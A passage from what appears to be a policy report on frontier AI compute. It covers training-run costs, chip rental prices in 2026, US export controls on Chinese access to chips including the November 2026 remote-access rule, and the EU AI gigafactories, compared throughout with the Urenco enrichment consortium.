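An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from each other, and here they achieve 40 per cent of that peak:

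10^27 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.53 × 10^12 chip-seconds ≈ 702 million chip-hours

Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 293,000 H100s. That is 1.5 per cent of the stock sold by the end of 2025, about a sixth of what OpenAI was using then, and almost exactly the size of Colossus 1. A developer that could do all the work with 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed, would need half as many. Without that speedup, a developer that could wait a year would need about 80,000, though by then the largest runs would probably be several times larger.

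The price of the run depends somewhat on whether it uses older or newer chips. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a news report reposted on an investors' forum by SpaceX资讯 (2026), gives rents for late November 2026 from Ornn, an index firm that tracks what customers actually pay. An H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory, cost $6.53 an hour. A B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, cost $9.07. Epoch AI counts a closely related Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the newer chips are cheaper for the same work.

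| Operations in the run | Chip-hours on H100s | H100s needed for 100 days | Share of stock sold by end of 2025 | Rent on H200s | Rent on B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 70 million | 29,000 | 0.15% | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 10^27 | 702 million | 293,000 | 1.5% | $4.6 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 5 × 10^27 | 3.5 billion | 1.5 million | 7.3% | $23 billion | $13 billion |

The last row assumes that the largest runs grow by one more year's trend beyond 10^27. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, only Google DeepMind and OpenAI had as many chips in use at the end of 2025 as such a run would need. But the stock of chips has also grown, and Epoch AI expected it to double or triple during 2026. If it does, a run of 10^27 would need only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of the stock by the end of the year.

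The figures cover only the final training run. A developer also needs compute for earlier experiments and staff who know how to keep hundreds of thousands of chips working together. A member that had relied on a consortium's staff might not have such people at home.

A government can afford to rent the compute. The run would cost $4.6 billion, about as much as Germany plans to spend on a one-third stake in Urenco.

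Relative to total supply, the training run uses about fifty times as much compute as one bomb uses enrichment, contrary to the usual contrast between scarce enrichment and abundant compute. The run uses 0.4 per cent of what the chips sold by the end of 2025 could do in a year, whereas the enrichment for one bomb uses about 0.008 per cent of a year's world capacity. The run is also thousands of times as expensive, since enrichment for a bomb would cost about $1 million at the June 2026 spot price. The bomb's enrichment is harder to buy only because sellers refuse such orders.

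### Whether rents were rising or falling

AI compute rents rose for most of 2026, which suggests that compute was not abundant in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent that year, and thought demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause.

By late November the reports seemed to conflict. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", but a chart in Parekh (2026), published in the industry newsletter *AI*, showed that B200 rents had risen by 48 per cent since late August.

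Comparing the dates resolves most of the conflict. According to Ornn, the B200's rent peaked on 8 November and then fell 8.8 per cent to $9.07. If the 48 per cent rise is also measured to $9.07, the rent was about $6.10 in late August and $9.95 at its peak. It was therefore falling in late November but still far above its summer level.

The reports also cover different kinds of rental. The Chinese news agency 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) relayed The Information's finding that rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips under multi-year contracts had fallen 30 to 40 per cent within weeks.

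| What customers rented | Change in rent | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in general | up about 30% | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| B200, on demand | up 48% | late August to late November | Parekh |
| B200, on demand | down 8.8% | from 8 November | SpaceX资讯, from Ornn |
| H200, on demand | down 16% | from 11 November | SpaceX资讯, from Ornn |
| B300, on demand | down 24% | from mid-October | SpaceX资讯, from Ornn |
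| Small Blackwell clusters from SpaceX | down 20–35% | November | Parekh, from SemiAnalysis |
| Some advanced chips, contracts of several years | down 30–40% | a few weeks | 财联社, from The Information |
| Large training clusters | still rising | late November | 财联社, from Musk |

Prices for long contracts fell further than the on-demand rent of a B200. A customer who signs for three or five years has to consider what compute will be worth over that whole period, and supply is about to grow. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan forecast that makers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. The fall in long-contract prices suggests that buyers and sellers expected compute to become cheaper, although it was still expensive at the time.

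Unsold servers do not necessarily mean spare compute either. 财联社 attributes weaker demand to higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres. Servers need a building and electricity before they can train anything, so they can pile up in warehouses while running clusters stay full. But some running capacity was also up for rent. Brokers told The Information, for its article *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had booked and no longer wanted.

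The evidence on large clusters, which matter most for a frontier run, is poor. The claim that their rents were still rising comes from Musk, whose company rents them out, and SpaceX's own prices only partly support it. The company cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, roughly what Anthropic and Google pay for large ones. Small customers had been paying extra because chips were hard to get, and they no longer do. The reports do not mention a similar cut for large customers. But SpaceX was also offering the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic was expected to give up. It was asking about $5 an hour per chip from early 2027, 23 per cent below the current rent.

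Even that cluster of 50,000 H200s could complete a run of only about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, and it would need more than a year and a half for a run of 10^27. Customers have usually reserved larger blocks long in advance. A state that needs 293,000 chips at once would probably have to find an owner willing to give up a whole cluster, as Anthropic did, or order one and wait for it.

Compute is therefore abundant in total, but not for a buyer who wants to rent it at short notice. At August 2025 rates for a three-year contract, the chips for a run of 10^27 would have cost $0.9 billion. Renting them on demand in November 2026 cost up to five times as much. The two kinds of contract are not strictly comparable, but the difference in length is not enough to explain the whole rise. In the model's terms, P rose steeply in little more than a year and then began to fall, for reasons unrelated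 to any consortium. Such swings are a problem for anyone designing a consortium, because owners who relied on high rents to keep members loyal would lose leverage whenever the chip industry overbuilt.

### Many owners, few governments

Four companies hold nearly all uranium enrichment capacity, whereas a buyer of compute has many more companies to approach. But compute is more concentrated by country. American companies own about three quarters or more of the world's AI compute, while Russia, which has the most enrichment capacity, has 44 per cent. Fewer companies make the chips than own them.

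One government can therefore do much of what took seven in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because it can set a condition for most of the market without first persuading its rivals to adopt it. The fall in rents in November gives some idea of its reach. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, and SemiAnalysis expected them to send more chips to the United States. 财联社 lists the resulting short-term American glut as one cause of the fall. These rules restrict who may use the chips, but they don't limit frontier training runs by permitted customers. The reported terms of SpaceX's contracts cover price, quantity and notice, and don't mention what the tenants may train.

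If the United States is a member of a jointly owned cluster, Washington could raise P for the other members by telling American companies not to rent them capacity for forbidden runs. No other member could do the same to the United States, whose companies would remain free to train whatever Washington allowed. The restrictions would bind members unequally, much as the Almelo treaty binds Germany and the Netherlands more tightly than Britain.

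If the United States stays out of the consortium, the members' most obvious outside option is to rent compute from American companies, and Washington decides whether they can. The consortium could expel a member that trained a forbidden model on rented chips, but it could not stop the companies from renting them out. Members could depend less on the United States by renting from European neoclouds or building national clusters like South Korea's. For now these would mostly run on Nvidia's chips, which the United States could still refuse to supply.

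## Chip export controls and Chinese developers' access to compute abroad

The United States has refused to supply China with its best AI chips since October 2022. For most of that time, Chinese companies could still legally rent the same chips in other countries, and Washington began to restrict those rentals only in November 2026. This is the closest thing to a real test of whether withholding compute restrains a developer that can get it elsewhere. The controls have made compute harder for Chinese developers to get, but the best Chinese models have usually stayed within a year of the best American ones.

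### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the chip export controls. The first set, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making such chips. The equipment restriction works slowly but may eventually matter more, because it limits how fast Chinese factories can make substitutes for the chips Nvidia is barred from selling to China.

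The first export controls covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed a chip for China, the H800, which matched the H100 at arithmetic but had slower links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to such chips from November 2023.

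Since then, a company headquartered in China has also needed a licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world. After Washington dropped a later set of rules, some exporters doubted that this requirement still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance of 31 May 2026, which confirmed that the requirement had never lapsed and that it also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

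### Why renting a chip was different from buying one

Export law traditionally governs the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the exception for renting computing capacity to an official opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing such capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014. It reasoned similarly that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology.

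A Chinese company needed a licence to buy a rack of H100s for a building in Malaysia, but could rent the same rack from the building's Malaysian owner without one. US Representative Josh Gottheimer complained that China could get around the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy" (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

Toll enrichment is also a service, but regulators can cap the enrichment level of the uranium that the customer takes away. Someone who rents compute to train a model takes away only a file. The United States wrote a rule in January 2025 to control exports of some trained models, but never enforced it and has since repealed it.

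### Chip sales in 2025 and 2026

That rule was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers. Industry and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

Policy on direct sales to China then changed direction several times. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, but allowed them again that summer. After a summit with Xi Jinping later in the year, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by replacing the presumption of refusal for such chips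 with case-by-case review, subject to a cap on volume and checks on remote users.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

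An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong could have completed the training run of 10^27 operations described earlier in about seven weeks. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October came to $2.4 billion, which would be only $4,000 a chip if they covered the whole stock. The estimated number of chips may therefore be too high, or Nvidia may have sold many of them in earlier quarters. Even if there were only half as many, the Chinese government was keeping out enough compute for a frontier training run when its own companies wanted more.

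On 17 November Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping these chips to China. It did not explain why. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months to relax the controls. The lost sales were about 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so the company, unlike Canada's uranium producers in 1977, could stop them at little cost.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS published its rule on renting compute, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The rule extends the licensing requirement to chips for any data centre abroad that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. BIS will consider licence applications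 case by case rather than impose an outright ban. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

A "significant volume" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which puts the threshold at

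12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

That is about 0.25% of what a run of 10^27 operations needs for 100 days, and BIS counts linked data centres together. The rule was clearly meant to catch projects much smaller than the largest training runs.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a second part of the rule, which now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt there if they file monthly reports. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions. Washington is thus using access to its market, as well as to its chips, as leverage, much as it used reactor financing to press South Korea in the 1970s.

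Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which would hurt a company that needs new chips every year more than one satisfied with the chips it has. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable.

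| Route to compute | Position in early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company buys Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse | Controls since 2022, as revised |
| Chinese company buys H200s for use in China | BIS decides case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping and Beijing limits imports | January 2026 rule |
| Chinese company buys advanced chips for a site abroad | Needs a licence | 2023 rule, confirmed in May 2026 |
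| Chinese company rents more than about 760 H100-equivalents abroad | Needs a licensed data centre, with 90 days' grace for existing services | November 2026 rule |
| Malaysian or Singaporean company buys advanced chips | Needs a licence | November 2026 rule |

Congress may tighten the controls further. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July to add three measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. The last senator whose approval the lawmakers needed gave it on 3 December. The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Act was not yet law. Since BIS already presumes refusal, it would mainly stop a president from changing course again.

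The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, deals with checks on customers. It would let cloud companies decide whether to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The November rule is stricter and requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. If a foreign data centre will not disclose who owns it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use.

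Lenders reacted to the rule within days. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion had run into delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The largest, of $6.6 billion, was for Malaysian data centres whose clients include ByteDance. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause making the borrower responsible for complying with American export controls, which could let the lenders declare a default. No borrower had lost a loan outright, but a data centre that may not receive its chips is risky to lend to, so the rule raises the price of capacity abroad even where BIS might eventually grant a licence.

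### How much compute the outside routes supply

Renting compute abroad was the most important legal route. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, cites an October study in which the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that data centres abroad could provide roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If China lost all of this capacity, its other sources would have to grow by half to make up the difference. That is an upper limit on the damage, because BIS may grant some licences and the exemption for recommendation systems protects part of the demand.

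Estimates of illegal diversion are much less certain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The low end would hardly matter to a country of China's size, while the high end would equal one of the world's largest clusters. Because smugglers hide their trade, the range may never narrow much. The chips also end up with many owners, who cannot easily combine them for one large run.

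China's own production of AI chips is growing, but from a low base. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The 910C has roughly 80 per cent of an H100's peak speed. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips, and in September 2026 Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful in the country.

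The next table compares these quantities with the 293,000 H100s needed to complete a run of 10^27 operations in 100 days. It counts each smuggled chip as one H100.

| Source of chips | Number | H100-equivalents | Share of what the run needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s held in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 600,000 | 205% |
| Huawei's planned output of the 910C in 2026 | 600,000 | about 480,000 | 164% |
| Chips smuggled in 2024, middle estimate | 140,000 | about 140,000 | 48% |
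| H200s delivered to each of several internet companies | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3% |

If Huawei met its plan, China could in principle carry out a frontier training run on a year's output of a single domestic chip model. In practice, Huawei's customers would divide the chips among themselves and use many of them to run finished models. But the size of Huawei's planned output explains why Beijing might turn away H200s. About the same number of H200s are held in Hong Kong, and imports on that scale would take customers from the chip industry that Beijing wants to build.

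### Whether the controls restrained Chinese developers

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in the week of the new rule and, according to Bloomberg, claimed that it rivals the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer's launch claim is weak evidence, but there is little sign that Chinese developers are ceasing to compete.

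The main evidence that the controls failed is that, four years after they began, Chinese developers usually match a model within a year if they can't match it already. If the goal is to keep a dangerous capability from certain groups altogether, a seven-month delay achieves almost nothing.

DeepSeek's V3 supports this reading. The company says the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, about 1/250 of what a run of 10^27 operations would need on H100s. A developer short of chips can work on using them more efficiently and learn from what competitors have shown to be possible. In the model at the start, P therefore falls over time even if nobody supplies more chips.

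However, a small gap in months can mean a large gap in compute. The compute used in the largest runs grows four to five times a year, so the leader's largest run uses 2.2 to 2.6 times as much compute as that of a developer following the same path seven months behind, and five to six and a half times as much as that of one fourteen months behind. Chinese developers could therefore be quite short of chips without falling years behind.

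Chinese developers' statements about compute suggest that export controls constrain them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule of Tencent's next models, as Chan reports. Lau was speaking to investors, whom a company does not alarm without reason, although executives may like having an outside cause for delays. Alibaba was more cautious, saying that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences.

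Chinese developers are held back by conditions of sale, not by a lack of money. Alibaba's capital spending in the July–September quarter was $7.6 billion, 60 per cent more than a year earlier and well above the rent for a run of 10^27 operations at November's prices. The company could pay for a frontier run out of one quarter's investment budget, yet it still complains about compute. Its position is much like that of a would-be buyer of weapons uranium, who is also limited by conditions of sale.

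Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. American companies were ahead before October 2022 and had more capital, so some of the seven-month gap would exist anyway. But Chinese developers might have caught up by now if they could have bought chips freely. The evidence fits a delay of a few months better than no effect or a decisive one. The rule on renting is too recent to have affected any model now in use, so the evidence so far comes from a period when the supplier refused to sell chips but let others rent them out.

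The controls' effect on domestic supply is just as hard to isolate. Lau expects all Chinese developers to rely on domestic chips in the longer run, and analysts in China say tighter controls will speed this up. Washington gave Urenco and Eurodif a similar push in the 1970s when it stopped taking new enrichment orders. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and its refusal of H200s shows that it will protect that industry even when Washington is willing to sell. The controls assured Huawei of customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia, but they also denied its manufacturers the best equipment, which has probably kept output below what those customers would buy.

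### How far the case applies to a consortium

China never agreed to these restrictions, which its main rival imposed. Beijing therefore has strong reasons, going well beyond any single model, to spend almost any amount on independence. The members of a jointly owned cluster would presumably be on better terms with each other and have less to gain from a forbidden run, but they would also be much less able to replace American chips. No European country has a company like Huawei, so if Washington applied the same rules to a small ally, P would rise further and stay high for longer than it has for China.

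Washington would have to choose to use export controls to support a consortium's rules. The current controls depend on the customer's nationality and, apart from the exemption for recommendation systems, little on how the chips are used. A consortium's rules would concern particular uses by members that the controls treat as trusted customers, so the current controls would not make it any harder for a member to get compute outside the consortium.

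To change that, the United States would have to make chip supplies to its allies conditional on the consortium's rules. It tried something similar with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, when most of those allies already had other suppliers. Most have no other supplier of AI chips, so the American position is stronger now. The policy would still depend on one government's politics. Washington relaxed its controls on the H200 in January 2026 after a summit and tightened its rules on renting in November after a scandal. The owner of a shared cluster could not plan around rules that change so quickly.

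## The EU's AI gigafactories and other shared clusters meant to widen access

No group of states yet owns a cluster large enough for a frontier training run. The nearest thing is a European programme to support up to seven large clusters called "AI gigafactories". Companies will build and run them, and the EU and its member states will buy computing time on them so that more Europeans can train and run advanced models in Europe. The public partners will have some power to turn users away, but most of the users they could refuse can get computing time elsewhere.

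### Buying time instead of owning chips

The EU and participating countries pay for shared supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). It has deployed twelve of them and oversees 19 "AI factories", smaller centres that help researchers and young companies use AI, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The most powerful AI factory uses JUPITER, a German machine equal to about 24,000 H100s. That is less than a tenth of Colossus 1, the cluster that Anthropic rented in May.

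*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) gave EuroHPC JU two ways to support larger facilities, called AI gigafactories. It can pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment and own the corresponding part for at least five years, or it can promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. Either way, one or more states must contribute at least as much as the EU, and the companies pay for everything else, including the running costs.

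EuroHPC JU took the second option. Under its *Tender Specifications* (2026), which set the terms for bidders in July, a group of companies and other investors will own and operate each gigafactory. The public partners will own none of the chips. They will act as a "strategic anchor customer", a large and reliable buyer whose orders make it easier for the companies to raise money. A company under EU control must lead the group, and critical operations must take place inside the EU. Other members may come from any OECD country, so American companies can take part.

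| | Medium gigafactories | Large gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at first (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Firm EU money for each | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for each, if the next budget allows | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Time the expanded cluster needs for a run of 10^27 operations | 390 days | 293 days |

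Of the EU money, €1 billion is firm, and the other €4 billion depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed on. The 17 per cent cap may also keep spending below the ceilings in the table. The EU would spend its full €1 billion on a large gigafactory only if the computing equipment cost about €5.9 billion, whereas the expected cost of a whole gigafactory in the tender is at least €4–5 billion.

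If the states only match the EU's contribution, public money will equal at most 34 per cent of the equipment's cost. The price of computing time also has to cover buildings, electricity and profit, so the public partners will probably get less than a third of the capacity.

Bidding for the large gigafactories closed on 3 December 2026. For the medium ones, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to commit their share. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for starting operations.

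### Who decides how the chips are used

EuroHPC JU's governing board sets the rules for the EU's share of the computing time. Public bodies get it free, as do small companies' innovation projects. The board may also give time to European projects that develop open frontier models. It would choose these projects by competition, and the developers would have to make their models widely available. A consortium set up to restrain its members would be unlikely to support open models, since nobody can recall a model file once its developer has published it.

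The operator sells the rest of the capacity to whom it likes, within limits. Each gigafactory will have a public governance body, made up of the European Commission and the states that help to pay for that site. The operator needs this body's prior approval for three kinds of decision:

- access agreements with non-European entities that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security
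- major changes of ownership, control or finances, including moving critical assets out of the EU
- a significant change in the gigafactory's strategic purpose.

A European customer's training run would normally fall under none of these. The tender requires gigafactories to comply with EU law on AI and data protection, but a company that sells its models in Europe must comply with those laws wherever it trains them. Like the American export controls, the approval rule depends mainly on who the customer is and much less on what it wants to train.

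A separate contract for each site will set out how its governance body works. EuroHPC JU's board needs 75 per cent of all votes to take decisions about these bodies, and the states' votes are proportional to the money they have committed. In the tender's example, two states contribute €120 million and €80 million. If the EU holds half the votes, as it does when the board selects the winning bids, the two states have 30 and 20 per cent. The EU and the larger contributor can then pass a decision with 80 per cent, but the EU and the smaller one have only 70. The smaller contributor therefore has no veto, whereas at Urenco each of the three governments has one.

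The most disputed terms concern hyperscalers. They may also become anchor customers and keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they take. The services they sell from it may be exempt from the gigafactory's sovereignty conditions, such as the rule that data must stay in the EU. User screening still applies to these services, because the tender requires it across the whole facility "without exception". But a hyperscaler will know far more about its own customers than the governance body does. The body monitors what types of users a gigafactory serves and how the operator screens them. If it finds the screening too weak, the tender provides only that the body may "suggest" additional measures.

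### What a refused user would do next

Refusal would hurt a start-up most. Suppose a start-up has free use of 1,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. That is 2.16 million chip-hours, which would have cost about $14 million at the on-demand rent for an H200 in late November 2026. Many start-ups could not pay this, so the public partners have leverage over them. But a company that cannot afford $14 million is far from being able to carry out a frontier training run.

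A large European company that pays for its own time would lose little, because it could rent from a neocloud. That neocloud might even be one of the companies behind a gigafactory. Nscale, one of the larger neoclouds, planned to bid with a group including Nokia and Telia for a gigafactory with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.

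If the customer were a hyperscaler, it would have most of the leverage. The five hyperscalers owned an average of nearly 3 million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025, so one that lost access to half of a large gigafactory would lose less than 2 per cent of its compute, while the operator would lose half of its business. If the operator had relied on that contract to borrow billions, it would be reluctant to enforce a rule that the customer disliked, and the governments that had supported it might be too.

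Chinese developers are in a different position because they are short of compute. A European refusal would close one of their remaining routes to it, but Washington's November rule on remote access has already largely closed that route. Without Washington's permission, a gigafactory with Nvidia chips could rent them only a little compute, even if its own governance body wanted to rent them more.

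| User | What the public partners could withhold | What the user would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up or university | Free computing time | Scale down, or apply to a smaller public supercomputer |
| Large European company | Very little | Rent from a neocloud or hyperscaler |
| Hyperscaler | Approval, if its contract raises security concerns | Use its own data centres |
| Chinese developer | Approval | Rely on Chinese chips, or on a data centre with an American licence |
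| Member state | A say in running the site, if outvoted | Build or rent a cluster of its own |

Member states matter most for the comparison with Urenco, and the regulation has no exclusivity rule or other provision to keep them from getting compute elsewhere. A state that builds a sufficiently powerful AI cluster at home can even ask for an official EuroHPC seal, and EuroHPC JU must then connect the cluster to the shared network. This suits a programme meant to give Europe as much compute as possible. In the model at the start, this support lowers P, the price of outside capacity, because the EU is helping its members to build that capacity.

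### A plan to pool compute

The EU programme supports many users with many projects, whereas *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that several states develop frontier models together. The proposal is for what the paper calls "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with considerable talent and computing capacity that cannot keep up with the United States or China on their own. The paper argues that these states become dependent if they adopt American or Chinese systems, because the supplier can restrict the service, copy their data or hold back its best models. Avoiding those systems, it argues, would leave them behind economically and militarily.

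The argument for pooling is that countries can split the cost of training a model, which stays the same however many of them use it afterwards. They would save little by sharing the cost of running it, because that rises with the number of users. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. Ten equal partners would each pay $660 million for the training run, which most mid-sized economies could afford.

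By this reasoning, the EU is spreading its money too thinly. It hopes for €10 billion of public and €20 billion of private investment, or about $34 billion at the exchange rate in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). That would pay for the leading cluster of 2028 with much left over. Split among seven gigafactories, it comes to less than $5 billion each. The funding rules encourage this split, because governments commit money to gigafactories on their own territory, and EuroHPC JU expects the sites to be in at least seven member states.

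Using seven sites puts less strain on any one electricity grid than using one, and a government can more easily defend the spending to its voters if the building is in its own country. Most users also don't need 100,000 chips at once. But by spreading the sites, the EU loses most of the benefit that Abecassis and colleagues expect from pooling.

They also want the partnership to use as little compute as possible that is foreign-owned or located in non-member states. They write that it could begin by renting, but that renting "creates substantial vulnerabilities over time". The contract for Colossus 1, with its 90 days' notice, illustrates the risk. A partnership that trained its models on compute rented on such terms would give the owner leverage over all its members at once.

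A partnership that refused to rent while waiting for its own compute would also start much further behind. The memo gave 2027 as the expected date for five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each, but now none is likely to open before 2028. If the largest training runs keep growing four to five times a year, they will be 8 to 11 times as large in mid-2028 as at the end of 2026. Renting while building seems better, as long as the partners do not let the rented capacity become a reason to postpone the building.

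Such a partnership's leverage over its members depends partly on how good open models are. Abecassis and colleagues reject these models as a substitute because their table of options puts them more than six months behind the best closed ones. But elsewhere in the memo they mention a lag of only three months for some capabilities. If the lag stays that short, a member would lose little by leaving, and L, its loss from expulsion, would be small. Abecassis and colleagues expect the lag to grow because governments will probably stop developers from releasing models that could serve as weapons. This is plausible, but the partnership's leverage would then depend on other governments' restrictions.

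The memo cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Their members joined forces to do something that none of them could do as well alone. They are a more accurate comparison for a project of this kind than Urenco as people usually cite it, though Urenco's founders actually joined forces for much the same reason.

### Whether the gigafactories are too small

The gigafactories can be smaller than press reports have suggested. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reported that each would house at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips, but the tender requires the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and only from the three large ones. About 40,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would be enough, or even fewer of a newer type. All seven gigafactories together must reach 600,000 H100-equivalents after expansion, which is 3 per cent of the AI chips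 sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and about a third of what OpenAI was using then.

The minimum size is low because it is based on Europe's own machines, not the leading developers' clusters. The regulation requires three to four times as many processors as the most powerful AI factories have, and the tender applies that multiple to JUPITER's 24,000. Operators may exceed this minimum by as much as they can finance, but they get no extra EU money for doing so.

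The public share is smaller still. In the first contract for a large gigafactory, 60 per cent of the public partners' time is for developing models and the rest for ready-made AI services, such as translation for public offices. If the partners had a third of 100,000 H100-equivalents and kept that division, a training run of 10^27 operations would take them about four years. They can ask for a large undivided block of chips for such a run, but the operator only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis".

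Supporters could answer that Europe can benefit without matching the largest training run. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about 28 hours. V3 dates from 2024, and this estimate excludes the compute DeepSeek spent on earlier experiments. Still, the example suggests that a large gigafactory could support dozens of serious projects a year. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, defended the programme by calling access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026).

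It is less certain that Europeans will use the gigafactories. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the tender admits hyperscalers because European demand may not fill them at first. The gigafactories would then rely for revenue partly on the companies whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. The tender asks bidders for a plan to win more European customers over time, but this is weak protection if those customers do not appear, because an operator with loans to repay will not leave its chips idle while it waits.

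### American chips and bargaining power

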